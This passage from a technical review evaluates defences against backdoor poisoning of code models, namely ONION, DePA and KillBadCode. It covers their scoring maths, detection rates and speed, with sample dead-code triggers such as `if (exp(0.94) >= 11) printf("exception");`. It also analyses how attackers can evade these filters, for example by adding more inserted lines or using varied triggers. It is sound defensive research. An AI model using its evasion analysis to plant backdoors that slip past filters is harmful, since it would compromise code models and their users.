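Sun and colleagues show ONION failing on a short C function. The inserted trigger is the line `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) printf("exception");`. The exponential of 0.94 is about 2.56, so the program never prints the message. Every token in this line scored below zero, while `static` and `uint8_t`, which belong to the function's declaration, scored above zero. A filter that deleted the flagged tokens would have damaged the declaration and left the trigger intact.

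They then tested ONION on four datasets, using CodeLlama as the language model and a threshold of zero. They poisoned 1% of the training examples with each of five attacks in turn. Two of the attacks inserted dead code, two added BadCode's name tokens and one renamed variables. In the table, the false positive rate and the first recall figure are averages over all five attacks. The second recall figure is the average for the two dead-code attacks.

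| Task and language | False positive rate | Recall, all attacks | Recall, dead code | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects, C | 69.19% | 25.08% | 16.7% | 23 h 15 min |
| Finding duplicate code, Java | 62.76% | 25.99% | 30.6% | 17 h 21 min |
| Code search, Python | 79.54% | 43.12% | 43.7% | 43 h 18 min |
| Code repair, Java | 73.71% | 31.97% | 21.2% | 31 h 26 min |

Yuan and colleagues report the same figures in their extended version of the study, so the two papers provide only one independent set of measurements.

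ONION detected BadCode's name tokens slightly more often than dead-code triggers, with an average recall of 36% against 28%. This fits the idea that a trigger made of many tokens is harder to catch one token at a time, although results varied widely between tasks.

At a 1% poisoning rate, about 219 of the defect dataset's 21,854 training examples would be poisoned. With the average rates in the table, ONION would catch about 55 of them and flag roughly 15,000 clean functions, so only about 0.4% of the flagged functions would be poisoned. Sun and colleagues report a precision of 8.26% for this task, which does not fit a 1% poisoning rate, so they may have calculated precision on a different mix of files. Their recall and false positive rates are safer to use.

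In all 20 combinations of task and attack, ONION was more likely to flag a clean file than a poisoned one. This is odd because poisoned files contain ordinary rare names just as clean files do, so the two rates should be similar if one flagged token anywhere in a file is enough. A poisoned file may have counted as found only if ONION flagged part of the trigger. Whatever the reason, these figures are not good evidence that poisoned files look unusually normal.

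The threshold may also have put ONION at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues treat zero as the standard setting, while Qi and colleagues recommend it only when there is no clean text for tuning. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer clean files, but also fewer poisoned ones.

### Would another threshold work?

We can answer this question with AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. Tsai and colleagues measured it when they compared ONION with DePA, their own method for scoring whole lines. They inserted four kinds of dead code into their programming problems and ran ONION with two language models, CodeGPT (124 million parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion).

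They also tried two tokenisers: a language model's own, which may split a variable name into several pieces, and a Python tokeniser, which keeps each name whole.

| Language model | Tokeniser | F1 score | AUROC | Localisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | Its own | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| CodeGPT | Python | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| CodeLlama | Its own | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CodeLlama | Python | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

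With CodeGPT, ONION did no better than guessing or flagging every file. With CodeLlama and its own tokeniser, ONION ranked a poisoned file above a clean one 61% of the time. That is only slightly better than chance, and no threshold could make it a useful filter.

Keeping names whole made ONION better at locating the inserted code. This makes sense because the later pieces of a split name are easy to predict from the first, and deleting one piece leaves a misspelt name. But it did not improve ONION's detection of poisoned files, and with CodeLlama both the F1 score and AUROC fell. A likely reason is that rare names in clean files also stand out more when kept whole. A screener who adapts ONION should therefore test detection and localisation separately when choosing a tokeniser.

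Even the localisation figures need to be compared with chance. In one test, Tsai and colleagues inserted a single piece of dead code into each poisoned program in MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The dead code made up 23% of the program, so picking places at random would have been right about 23% of the time. ONION with CodeLlama scored 0.14 with the model's own tokeniser and 0.27 with the Python tokeniser.

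They repeated this test with up to 20 pieces of dead code in each poisoned program, and ONION's F1 score with CodeLlama's own tokeniser fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Tsai and colleagues attribute this to the dead code that remains after ONION removes a word. Extra dead code can also raise the average loss per token, and a token gets a positive score only if its own loss exceeds that average. Localisation accuracy rose to 0.86, but by then 86% of each poisoned program was dead code.

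ONION was also slow. With CodeLlama on two high-end graphics cards, it processed an average of 3.71 programs per minute. Tsai and colleagues measured 2.92 per minute on one of the datasets, MathQA-Python. At that rate, screening its 21,495 short programs would take about five days.

### If the defender knew the length of the trigger

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* describes a test that is more generous to the defender, who is assumed to know how many tokens the trigger has and inspects exactly that many from the top of ONION's ranking. The triggers were the fixed and grammar-generated dead code from the earlier work on method names. The researchers ranked tokens with CodeGPT, CodeBERT and the poisoned models.

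Between 16% and 42% of the tokens the defender would inspect belonged to the trigger, depending on the task, trigger and model. The fixed trigger has roughly a dozen tokens and the functions averaged about 125, so about a tenth of randomly picked tokens would have belonged to the trigger. ONION's ranking was better than chance, but most of the tokens at the top were clean, even though the test used information that a real defender would not have.

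The researchers nevertheless list ONION among the methods that can detect these poisoned examples. That view is easier to defend for a model in use, where deleting a few trigger tokens from an input may stop the backdoor from activating and a mistake affects only that input. Someone cleaning a training set has to decide which files to discard. Deleting only the flagged tokens is a poor alternative because Tsai and colleagues warn that it can remove keywords and punctuation and leave code that no longer parses.

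### A single cut-off for whole files

It would be much quicker to compute one perplexity per file and discard those above a cut-off. Sun and colleagues tested this idea by scoring a set of clean C functions with their n-gram model, before and after inserting either `rb` or a line of dead code.

Both insertions raised perplexities overall, but the clean and poisoned distributions still overlapped heavily, and the researchers concluded that it was difficult to find a cut-off that separated them.

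Comparing both versions of each function revealed the shift in perplexity. A screener has only one version of each file and can't tell whether the file's perplexity is high because someone added a line or because the code was always unusual.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the average negative log-probability per token is normally distributed across clean files, with a mean of 1.0 nat and a standard deviation of 0.25. The ten-token line in the earlier example raises the average of a 30-token file by 0.125, or half a standard deviation. A 12-token insertion in the 400-token file from the first section raises it by only 0.058. The table shows how well a cut-off that flags 5% of clean files would detect poisoned files if they all shifted by the same amount.

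| Clean file length | Insertion | Rise in average cost | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 10 tokens | 0.125 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 400 tokens | 12 tokens | 0.058 | 0.57 | 8% |

On these assumptions, a rule like SynthCoder's, which discards the least predictable 5% of samples, would leave about nine in ten of the poisoned files in the training set. Lowering the cut-off enough to catch half of the poisoned 400-token files would also discard about 41% of the clean ones.

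## Scoring line by line

Most dead-code triggers fill one to three whole lines, so a line is a more natural unit to remove than a token. Tsai and colleagues built DePA (Dead Code Perplexity Analysis) on this idea. Earlier research that scored lines to find ordinary bugs gives a first indication of how well surprising lines point to problems.

### Surprising lines and ordinary bugs

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested whether buggy lines are harder to predict than others. They collected 8,296 bug fixes from the histories of ten Java projects and treated the lines that each fix deleted as buggy. Their language model combined an n-gram model, trained on the project's other files, with a record of token sequences in the file being scored. They defined a line's entropy as the average surprise of its tokens, in bits.

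In fixes that deleted one or two lines, the buggy lines had 1.67 to 1.80 bits more entropy than other lines, so on average the model gave their tokens roughly a third of the probability it gave tokens in other lines. When larger fixes of up to 30 lines were included, the gap fell to 0.80 to 0.84 bits, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the entropies of buggy and ordinary lines overlapped heavily.

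Entropy also depended on the kind of line. Declarations of classes and methods scored high because they introduce new names, while the first line of a `for` loop scored low. Ray and colleagues therefore compared each line only with lines of the same type:

$$z = \frac{\text{entropy of the line} - \text{mean entropy for its type}}{\text{standard deviation for its type}}$$

They then gave more weight to types of line that had often contained bugs in the past. For a reviewer who could read only 5% of the code, ranking lines by raw entropy scored on average just 17% better than picking them at random, on a measure of bugs found per line read. With both adjustments, the ranking scored more than twice as well as random on almost every project, and about as well as PMD and FindBugs, two common bug-finding tools.

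Two of the model's mistakes are relevant to poisoning. It missed a copy-paste bug, in which a programmer had forgotten to change a variable name, because the copied line was familiar. It also gave a high score to a harmless logging statement that was new to the project. One of the standard dead-code triggers is also a logging call, so a filter could easily make the same mistake with clean files.

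*Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) kept line entropy but replaced the n-gram model with a recurrent network that predicts one character at a time.

### How DePA scores a line

Tsai and colleagues give three reasons for scoring lines:

- A line of code usually does one job, so a foreign line should stand out more than a foreign token.
- Dead code has no effect on the program's execution, and they argue that its role as a trigger is easier to see in whole lines.
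- A line that looks odd on its own may be normal in its file, so a filter should compare it with the file's other lines.

The second reason is the weakest because a language model does not run the code, so it cannot directly measure whether a line has any effect. The method depends on the other two reasons.

DePA takes a programming task, made up of a text description and a program of *n* lines, and works as follows:

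1. Remove line *j*, put the description in front of the remaining code, and compute the perplexity, *P*(*j*), with CodeLlama. Repeat this for every line.
2. Give each line *i* a score, *L*(*i*), which is the average of all these perplexities except *P*(*i*).
3. Compute the mean, *μ*, and standard deviation, *σ*, of the line scores in this program.
4. Flag line *i* if *L*(*i*) is greater than *μ* + *Tσ*, where *T* is 1.5 by default. If DePA flags any line, it classifies the whole program as poisoned.

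The score in step 2 is:

$$L(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\sum_{j} P(j) - P(i)\right)$$

*L*(*i*) averages the perplexities of all the versions of the program that contain line *i*, and leaves out only the version without it. If line *i* makes the rest of the program harder to predict, the versions that contain it have higher perplexities and *L*(*i*) rises.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix squares each line score before computing the mean and standard deviation, a step missing from the main text. Anyone who reimplements DePA therefore has to choose between two versions, but the choice matters very little.

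### What the score measures

Some algebra makes the method simpler. Write *P̄* for the mean of the perplexities *P*(*j*) and *σ*ₚ for their standard deviation. The mean of the line scores is also *P̄*, and subtracting it from a line's score gives:

$$L(i) - \bar{P} = \frac{\bar{P} - P(i)}{n-1}$$

The standard deviation of the line scores is *σ*ₚ / (*n* − 1). Dividing one by the other removes the factor of *n* − 1, so the number of standard deviations by which line *i* exceeds the mean is:

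$$z(i) = \frac{\bar{P} - P(i)}{\sigma_P}$$

DePA flags a line when *z*(*i*) is above 1.5. ONION scores a deletion as *p*₀ − *P*(*i*), where *p*₀ is the perplexity of the complete text. DePA's *z*(*i*) is exactly this leave-one-out score applied to lines and standardised within each file, because standardising cancels *p*₀.

Squaring barely changes this. Suppose a ten-line program has a mean perplexity of 3.0, and removing one line lowers the perplexity to 2.5. That line's score is only 0.056 above the mean because the difference is divided by *n* − 1. Squaring scores in such a small range stretches all the differences by almost the same factor, so the line's relative position changes by about 1%.

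More importantly, the normalisation makes DePA's scores relative. ONION measures whether a deletion makes the text easier to predict, but DePA measures only whether it helps more than deleting other lines. If every deletion makes a program harder to predict, DePA can still flag the line whose removal raises perplexity the least.

In an invented example, a program has eight clean lines and two inserted ones. Removing any clean line gives a perplexity of 3.0, and removing either inserted line gives 2.5. The ten perplexities have a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so each inserted line scores (2.9 − 2.5) / 0.2 = 2.0 and DePA flags both.

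Suppose the attacker inserts four lines instead of two, with the same perplexities. The program now has 12 lines, with a mean perplexity of 2.83 and a standard deviation of 0.236. Each inserted line scores 1.41, and DePA flags nothing, because the extra dead code has moved the mean closer to the inserted lines' perplexity and increased the standard deviation.

In general, if *k* of the *n* lines are inserted and all have the same effect, each scores

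$$z = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

The gap between 3.0 and 2.5 does not appear in this formula, so in this idealised case the score depends only on the share of inserted lines, however much the trigger disturbs the program. With *T* at 1.5, DePA flags the inserted lines as long as they make up less than about 31% of the program. The table gives the shortest program in which it would flag them, counting both clean and inserted lines.

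| Inserted lines | Shortest program flagged at *T* = 1.5 | Shortest program flagged at *T* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 lines | 5 lines |
| 2 | 7 lines | 10 lines |
| 3 | 10 lines | 14 lines |
| 4 | 14 lines | 19 lines |

In a program of three lines or fewer, no line's perplexity can be more than 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the individual values are, so DePA can never flag such a program at its default setting. Very short functions are common in code datasets, and a screener would need another check for them.

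### Why clean files get flagged

Tsai and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean as a compromise. In a normal distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation above the mean and about 2% are more than two, so they expected a threshold of 1 to flag too much and a threshold of 2 to miss too much.

These percentages apply to single lines, but DePA flags a program if any of its lines crosses the threshold. About 7% of values in a normal distribution are more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a longer program is more likely to contain a line that scores that high. The table gives a rough estimate of how often a clean program would have such a line, assuming line scores are independent and normally distributed.

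| Lines in a clean program | Flagged at *T* = 1.5 | Flagged at *T* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 21% |
| 11 | 53% | 27% |
| 27 | 85% | 54% |
| 58 | 98% | 82% |

DePA would be almost useless on long files if this were the only factor. Its results on short programs are better than expected from the table, probably because real line scores are skewed. Deleting some lines, such as the one that names a function and its arguments, makes much of the following code harder to predict.

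Suppose that removing the essential line from a clean ten-line program gives a perplexity of 4.0, while removing any other line gives 3.0. The 4.0 is three standard deviations above the mean, but DePA ignores deviations in that direction. The other nine lines each score only 0.33, so the program passes.

An essential line can hide poisoned lines in the same way. In the earlier program with eight clean and two inserted lines, raising one clean line's perplexity from 3.0 to 4.0 lowers the inserted lines' scores from 2.0 to 1.29, and DePA misses them.

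### Results on programming problems

Tsai and colleagues tested DePA on the same four sets of Python problems as ONION: MBPP (beginners' exercises), HumanEval (short algorithmic tasks), MathQA-Python (mathematical questions) and APPS (competition problems).

| Dataset | Programs | Average lines per program |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | 8.34 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 8.71 |
| MathQA-Python | 21,495 | 10.95 |
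| APPS | 8,765 | 26.93 |

They poisoned 5% of the programs with four types of trigger. One fixed type and one grammar-generated type came from an earlier study of method names, and another of each came from an earlier study of code search. The language model was CodeLlama-7B-Instruct.

DePA's average F1 score was 0.28 and its AUROC was 0.80, while no version of ONION exceeded 0.14 on F1 or 0.61 on AUROC. This clear improvement is good evidence for removing whole lines, although DePA still fails to separate many poisoned programs from clean ones.

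Tsai and colleagues report F1 scores for individual triggers only on MBPP and HumanEval, which together contain less than 4% of the programs. A 5% poisoning rate leaves about 49 poisoned programs in MBPP and eight in HumanEval, so catching or missing one HumanEval program noticeably changes the score. With one trigger per poisoned program, F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.29 on MBPP and from 0.19 to 0.27 on HumanEval. The average of 0.28 also includes tests with several triggers in each program, and it falls to 0.26 without them.

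Results are missing for the longer programs, where a relative test would be expected to flag more clean files. Ordinary source files often run to hundreds of lines, so anyone screening them has no F1 score for similar files.

Average F1 peaked at 0.45 with the threshold *T* at 1.9, well above the 0.28 at the default threshold, although Tsai and colleagues describe the default as giving comparable results. They found the peak on the same data they used for testing, so 1.9 may not be the best setting for another dataset.

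### More dead code, higher F1

In the idealised example, adding dead code made the inserted lines harder to find. Tsai and colleagues found that it made them easier to find when they put up to 20 triggers in each poisoned MBPP program. They report the share of dead code for one trigger and for 20, and both fit an average of 2.5 lines per trigger. That average gives the shares for the rows in between.

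| Triggers per poisoned program | Share of dead code | F1 score | Localisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Tsai and colleagues attribute the rise in F1 to DePA removing a whole line of dead code at a time. But this would not explain why DePA lost its advantage over random picking in locating that code. Its accuracy with one trigger was 95%, far better than the 23% expected from picking lines at random, but with 10 or 20 triggers it did no better than random picking would.

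Program length is a more likely explanation. Adding twenty triggers lengthens a program from about eight lines to about 58, which makes it much more likely that some line will score above the threshold. That line is usually dead code because most of the lines are. The clean programs stay short, so the poisoned ones become easier to tell apart, but this has little to do with recognising a trigger.

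The inserted lines also differ from one another, unlike those in the idealised example, so one can stand out from the rest. The handling of repeated lines may also contribute. The pseudocode stores scores under the text of each line, so if the researchers' program does the same, 20 copies of a line count only once in the mean and standard deviation.

These results also allow a rough estimate of DePA's error rates, which the paper does not report. The clean programs should be nearly the same in every row, so the false positive rate should be too. Even with perfect recall, an F1 score of 0.41 at a 5% poisoning rate requires a false positive rate of at most about 15%. With that false positive rate, an F1 score of 0.28 means DePA caught about 63% of the programs with a single trigger. If recall was less than perfect with 20 triggers, both the 15% and the 63% must be lower. So on short exercises,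 DePA probably missed more than a third of the poisoned programs in the most realistic of these tests.

### Finding the inserted lines

DePA's average localisation accuracy was 0.85, about twice ONION's best average. The table gives the range across the four trigger types when each poisoned program contained only one.

| Dataset | Localisation accuracy |
|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.90–0.98 |
| HumanEval | 0.92–1.00 |
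| MathQA-Python | 0.64–0.92 |
| APPS | 0.62–0.83 |

Accuracy fell on the longer programs, as expected if they contain more clean lines that happen to stand out. Still, two or three inserted lines make up less than a tenth of an average APPS program, so even 0.62 is far better than chance.

Tsai and colleagues call this measure the precision of finding poisoned segments. Precision doesn't count the lines of dead code that DePA left unflagged, so a method that always found the first line of a trigger and never the second could have perfect precision. That would be good enough for deciding where to start reading a flagged file, but not for deleting the trigger automatically.

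### Speed

DePA calculates perplexity once per line, while ONION calculates it once per token, so DePA is much faster with the same language model. The table shows how many programs each method processed per minute.

| Dataset | DePA (CodeLlama) | ONION (CodeLlama) | ONION (CodeGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 149.46 | 9.10 | 120.49 |
| HumanEval | 129.47 | 2.37 | 46.35 |
| MathQA-Python | 68.23 | 2.92 | 36.06 |
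| APPS | 5.47 | 0.43 | 14.13 |
| Average of the four | 88.16 | 3.71 | 54.26 |

ONION with CodeGPT, a much smaller model, was more than twice as fast as DePA on APPS. The average in the last row understates the effect on total scanning time, because most of the work is in the longer programs. At these rates, scanning all 31,398 programs would take DePA about 32 hours and ONION with CodeGPT about 20. DePA would still be the better choice, since ONION with CodeGPT did no better than guessing.

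DePA slows down as programs get longer. A program with twice as many lines needs twice as many calculations, each on about twice as much code, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. APPS programs average about 2.5 times as many lines as those in MathQA-Python, which suggests about six times the work, but DePA took more than 12 times as long per program. Long problem descriptions may account for some of the difference, because DePA includes the description in every calculation. A few very long programs could also have raised the average time.

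Tsai and colleagues also give total processing times, including 944 seconds (about 16 minutes) for MathQA-Python and 4,804 seconds for APPS. These match the rates above only if DePA processed just the poisoned 5% of each dataset. At those rates, scanning all of MathQA-Python would take more than five hours.

### Where line scores break down

In Python, a condition and the code it controls usually occupy separate lines, so removing one line of a trigger leaves the other behind. Removing `while random() > 68:` leaves a print statement with an unexpected indent, and removing the print statement leaves a loop with no body. Both are invalid Python, and a model trained on working code should assign them low probability.

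In an invented example, a program has a two-line trigger and eight clean lines of ten tokens each. The clean lines have an average surprisal of 1 nat per token. The trigger's first line has eight tokens and a total surprisal of 20 nats, and its second has five tokens and a total of 10 nats. Removing the first trigger line raises the surprisal of the neighbouring code by 6 nats, removing the second raises it by 4, and removing a clean line raises it by 3.

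| Line removed | Remaining cost | Remaining tokens | Perplexity | DePA's score, *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any clean line | 103 | 83 | 3.46 | −0.47 |
| `while random() > 68:` | 96 | 85 | 3.09 | 2.60 |
| `print("warning")` | 104 | 88 | 3.26 | 1.20 |

DePA correctly flags the program because the first line of the trigger scores well above the threshold of 1.5. But the second line scores below it, so deleting only the flagged line would leave a stray print statement that stops the program from running. Removing both lines would reduce the perplexity to 2.72, a much clearer signal. A filter could try removing every group of two or three neighbouring lines, which would take two or three times as much computation, but Tsai and colleagues did not test this.

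A line of code doesn't always match a statement. Tsai and colleagues note that Python programmers often split a long statement over several lines. Removing one of those lines may leave a bracket open, which disrupts the score of harmless code. In C++, semicolons separate statements, so one line can hold several. If a trigger shared its line with useful code, DePA could remove it only by removing the useful code too. Scoring complete statements from a syntax tree might avoid both problems, but it would require a parser for each language. All the published tests used Python.

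Differences between programming languages can also help a line-based filter. The C trigger that Sun and colleagues inserted, a condition followed by `printf`, fits on one line, so the filter can remove it without leaving part of a statement behind.

Every program in the four datasets comes with a text explaining what the code should do, which may help the model recognise a line unrelated to the task. Files from GitHub usually have no such text, and Tsai and colleagues do not report how well DePA works on code alone.

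Tsai and colleagues warn that DePA may produce false positives when an attacker renames variables or functions, but missed files are probably a greater danger. When BadCode's trigger is in a function's name, DePA can remove it only by removing the whole line that declares the function. That line is one of those the rest of the code depends on most, so removing it is likely to raise the perplexity, which would give the line a low score.

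Renaming a variable causes a different problem, because the name may appear on many lines and removing one line leaves the others. Renaming may also have little effect on perplexity. *RepoMark* (2025) describes a way for programmers to find out whether a company has trained a model on their code, by renaming a few variables before publishing it. The renaming changed 3.61 tokens per 100 lines and raised the average perplexity only from 1.04 to 1.11.

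Tsai and colleagues also tested triggers designed to evade DePA. On MBPP, again with 5% of the programs poisoned, DePA's F1 score was 0.19 and its localisation accuracy was 0.70. Both were lower than for ordinary triggers, though F1 was still about twice the score for flagging every program. They conclude that DePA has some resilience, but acknowledge that their search may have missed the most difficult triggers, so a determined attacker could do better.

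### Work since DePA

Tsai and colleagues published DePA in February 2025, and they appear to be the only ones who have tested it, on short Python programs with triggers from two earlier papers. Later researchers have tested other filters instead. In *Train in Vain* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues tried a wide range of defences, including Sun and colleagues' KillBadCode but not DePA, against redundant code that does run.

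*DCE-LLM* also looks for dead code line by line, but without relying on perplexity. A small CodeBERT model picks out suspicious lines, and a larger language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples of dead code, classifies them as dead or not and generates an explanation. But the system is meant to remove dead code in general, so it would presumably also flag any that programmers left behind innocently.

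*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a filter for ordinary text that might remedy DePA's tendency to flag clean files. It checks documents that a language model looks up before answering a question. The filter splits each document into two parts and measures the difference between their perplexities, on the theory that poisoned text is less consistent than clean text. DePA also compares parts of the same document, but this filter bases its threshold on the differences usually found in clean documents, so the user can choose roughly what share of clean text to flag.

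A screener could do the same with DePA's scores by running DePA on a trusted sample of clean files, recording the highest line score in each, and flagging a new file only if its highest score is unusually high for a clean file of similar length. This would avoid flagging long files merely because they have more lines. It would not catch a trigger that scores no higher than the most unusual line in an ordinary file.

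## Pooling scores over the whole corpus

ONION and DePA judge each file on its own, so a harmless rare name can look as suspicious as a trigger. But a rare name usually appears in only a few files, while an attacker has to repeat a trigger across many files before a model learns it. KillBadCode, which Sun and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in May 2025, uses this repetition. It scores tokens much as ONION does, then adds up each token's scores over the whole dataset.

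### The naturalness of code

KillBadCode relies on the idea that programmers write repetitive code. Hindle and colleagues argued in 2012 that software can be very complex in theory, but that in practice "even a fairly simple statistical model can capture a surprising amount of regularity". They called this property naturalness. They also found that n-gram models stopped improving at 4-grams, which predict each token from the three before it.

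If ordinary code is this regular, code that someone inserts without regard to its surroundings should stand out. The comparison of 20 clean and 20 poisoned snippets described earlier is the evidence that this irregularity separates planted dead code from innocent leftovers.

The published example of innocent dead code also casts doubt on that comparison. It is a Python function that calculates a discount and prints "No discount applied" if the discount type is "none". Sun and colleagues call the print statement unreachable, but in the code they show, it runs whenever someone passes "none" with a valid price. If the other clean snippets were similar, the test compared planted dead code with ordinary code that runs.

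KillBadCode doesn't depend on this distinction. One project's leftover print statement rarely matches another's, so harmless dead code is less likely to accumulate a high total score across a dataset.

### How KillBadCode works

The method has six steps:

1. Train a 4-gram model on about 2,000 clean snippets in the same programming language. This took between 1 and 14 seconds in the experiments.
2. Split each snippet in the suspect dataset into tokens with CodeLlama's tokeniser, and compute the snippet's cross-entropy, *H*(*s*).
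3. Remove each token in turn and compute the cross-entropy again. If it falls, record the size of the fall. If it rises, record nothing.
4. Add up the recorded falls for each distinct token over the whole dataset.
5. Rank the tokens by their totals and treat the top ten as triggers.
6. Delete every training example that contains any of the ten.

Steps 3 and 4 give each token *t* the total

$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{s}\;\sum_{i:\,s_i = t} \max\bigl(0,\; H(s) - H(s_{-i})\bigr)$$

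where *s*₋ᵢ is snippet *s* without its *i*-th token.

The method deletes whole examples because removing just the trigger would leave the attacker's answer in place. In a dataset for finding defects, for instance, the attacker labels a faulty function as sound, and removing the trigger doesn't correct that label.

A reimplementation of KillBadCode should compute cross-entropy as an average per token. The formula in Yuan and colleagues' extended version is a plain sum, although their overview diagram appears to divide by length. With a sum, removing almost any token lowers the score because there are fewer tokens to add up, so brackets and commas would get the largest totals. Averaging makes a token score above zero under the same condition as in ONION.

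The method always selects ten tokens, so it would delete some files from a perfectly clean dataset too.

### Why `rb` stands out and `hex` does not

Sun and colleagues show the effect of pooling by comparing `rb`, the token that the BadCode attack adds to names, with `hex`, an ordinary token. In one snippet, removing `hex` lowers perplexity more than removing `rb`, but when they add up the changes over all the snippets, `rb` has by far the higher total.

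These invented figures show how that can happen in a dataset of 20,000 files, of which 1% are poisoned.

| Token | Files containing it | Average fall per file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rb` | 200 | 0.16 | 32 |
| `hex` | 20 | 0.30 | 6 |

`hex` looks almost twice as suspicious as `rb` in a single file, but `rb` scores more than five times as high over the whole dataset because it appears in ten times as many files.

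Pooling also helps KillBadCode detect dead-code triggers. Most tokens in a dead-code line score below zero in any one file, but only one of them, such as an unusual number or the line's first token, needs to reach the top ten. A fixed trigger puts the same tokens in every poisoned file, so even small positive scores add up. Grammar-generated triggers spread their scores over more tokens, and the top ten must include enough of those tokens to cover every variant.

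The advantage shrinks as poison becomes rarer. If only 20 files contained `rb`, its total would be 3.2, about half that of `hex`. Sun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% for one attack on code repair data and found every poisoned example each time, while the false positive rate rose from 1.25% to 6.25%. They also found every poisoned example in samples as small as 1,000 snippets. They did not test rates below 1%, so their results don't show how rare a trigger can be before it drops out of the top ten.

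### Recall and false positives

The main experiment used the same four datasets and five attacks as the ONION test, with 1% of the training examples poisoned. KillBadCode found every poisoned example in all 20 combinations. The table gives its false positive rates.

| Attack | Finding defects, C | Finding duplicates, Java | Code search, Python | Code repair, Java | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
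| BadCode, one token | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% | 1.99% |
| BadCode, five tokens | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% | 5.00% |
| Dead code, fixed | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% | 2.63% |
| Dead code, grammar | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% | 8.66% |
| Renamed variables | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% | 15.77% |

The 20 rates average 6.8%, but the abstract gives 8.30%. The mean of the paper's four task averages (10.07%, 9.06%, 6.12% and 1.59%) is slightly lower, at 6.7%, partly because the 1.59% is lower than the individual results imply. The paper also gives 10.07% as the highest false positive rate, but that is the highest task average. The rate for one attack reached 23.43%.

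Varied triggers led to more false positives than fixed ones in every task, probably because their tokens include more words that ordinary programmers use. With renamed variables in C, nearly a quarter of the clean functions contained at least one of the ten selected tokens. KillBadCode would therefore delete about 5,100 clean functions to remove 219 poisoned ones. The paper reports a precision of 78% for this test, which is far too high for a dataset with 1% poison.

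KillBadCode took 5 to 43 minutes per dataset, processing roughly 1,100 to 9,300 functions a minute, while ONION took 17 to 43 hours.

A test by other researchers suggests the false positive rate can be much higher. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports KillBadCode's results on three Python datasets with 5% of the examples poisoned. For fixed and grammar-generated dead code, recall was again about 100%, but F1 was only 0.35 to 0.45. If the researchers calculated F1 on the full datasets, the false positive rate must have been between 13% and 20%, compared with 3% to 5% for dead code in Sun and colleagues' Python test.

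Recall is also less reliable than the original results suggest. In the same study, KillBadCode found only 18% to 29% of the poisoned examples from two newer attacks whose triggers vary between files. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), which covers systems that look up existing code before writing their own, reports recall of 100% on older attacks but 55% to 70% on a newer one.

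### Retraining on the filtered data

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned CodeBERT on clean data, on poisoned data and on poisoned data filtered by KillBadCode. The table shows the results averaged over the five attacks.

| Effect of the trigger | Clean data | Poisoned data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function classed as free of defects | 30.82% | 99.24% | 33.53% |
| Code pair classed as not duplicates | 1.61% | 100% | 4.00% |
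| Attacker's function written as the repair | 0% | 100% | 3.82% |
| Average position in search results (0% is the top) | 47.22% | 5.03% | 55.34% |

The clean model scores 30.82% for defects because CodeBERT often misses them even without a backdoor, and each miss counts as a success for the attacker. Against that baseline, filtering removed almost all of the attack's effect. The larger StarCoder-1B showed the same pattern on the defect data, with rates of 57.79% after training on clean data, 98.14% on poisoned data and 57.36% on filtered data.

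Losing clean examples did little harm. Even for the attack with a 23.43% false positive rate, accuracy on normal functions fell only from 62.79% to 61.96%. Deleting clean examples might matter more in a small fine-tuning set, which has fewer similar examples to replace them.

The repair results are the closest of these to code generation, because the model writes a corrected function. The attacker instead wanted it to write a function named `evil` that shuts down the program. After training on data with 1% dead-code poison, the model did so in essentially every test with a trigger. This is more direct evidence that dead code can change what a code-writing model produces than the method-name experiments provide. However, the attacker's output was a single fixed function that any developer would notice, and the experiments did not test open-ended generation from a prompt.

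KillBadCode's reported recall implies that it removed every example poisoned with BadCode's five tokens, but the retrained model still wrote the attacker's function 15.18% of the time. A model trained only on clean data never did. Some poisoned examples may have remained in the training set, or the recall and retraining experiments may have used different versions of the data.

### Why a smaller scoring model worked better

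CodeLlama had a high false positive rate when it replaced the 4-gram model in a test on defect data poisoned with the token `rb`. The full comparison also included CodeBERT.

| Scoring model | False positive rate | Recall | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 3.81% | 100% | 20 min |
| CodeBERT | 65.24% | 59.87% | 6 h 33 min |
| CodeLlama | 92.87% | 100% | 21 h 18 min |

CodeLlama's perfect recall means little because nearly 93% of the clean functions also contained a selected token. Its top ten must have included at least one very common token. Any rule that deletes so much of the dataset will catch most of the poison. CodeBERT did worse than random selection, flagging a smaller share of the poisoned functions than of the clean ones.

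An unfamiliar token disrupts an n-gram model more than a transformer. In a 4-gram model, the three tokens after `rb` are also hard to predict, because each has `rb` in its context. Removing `rb` returns all of these predictions to normal.

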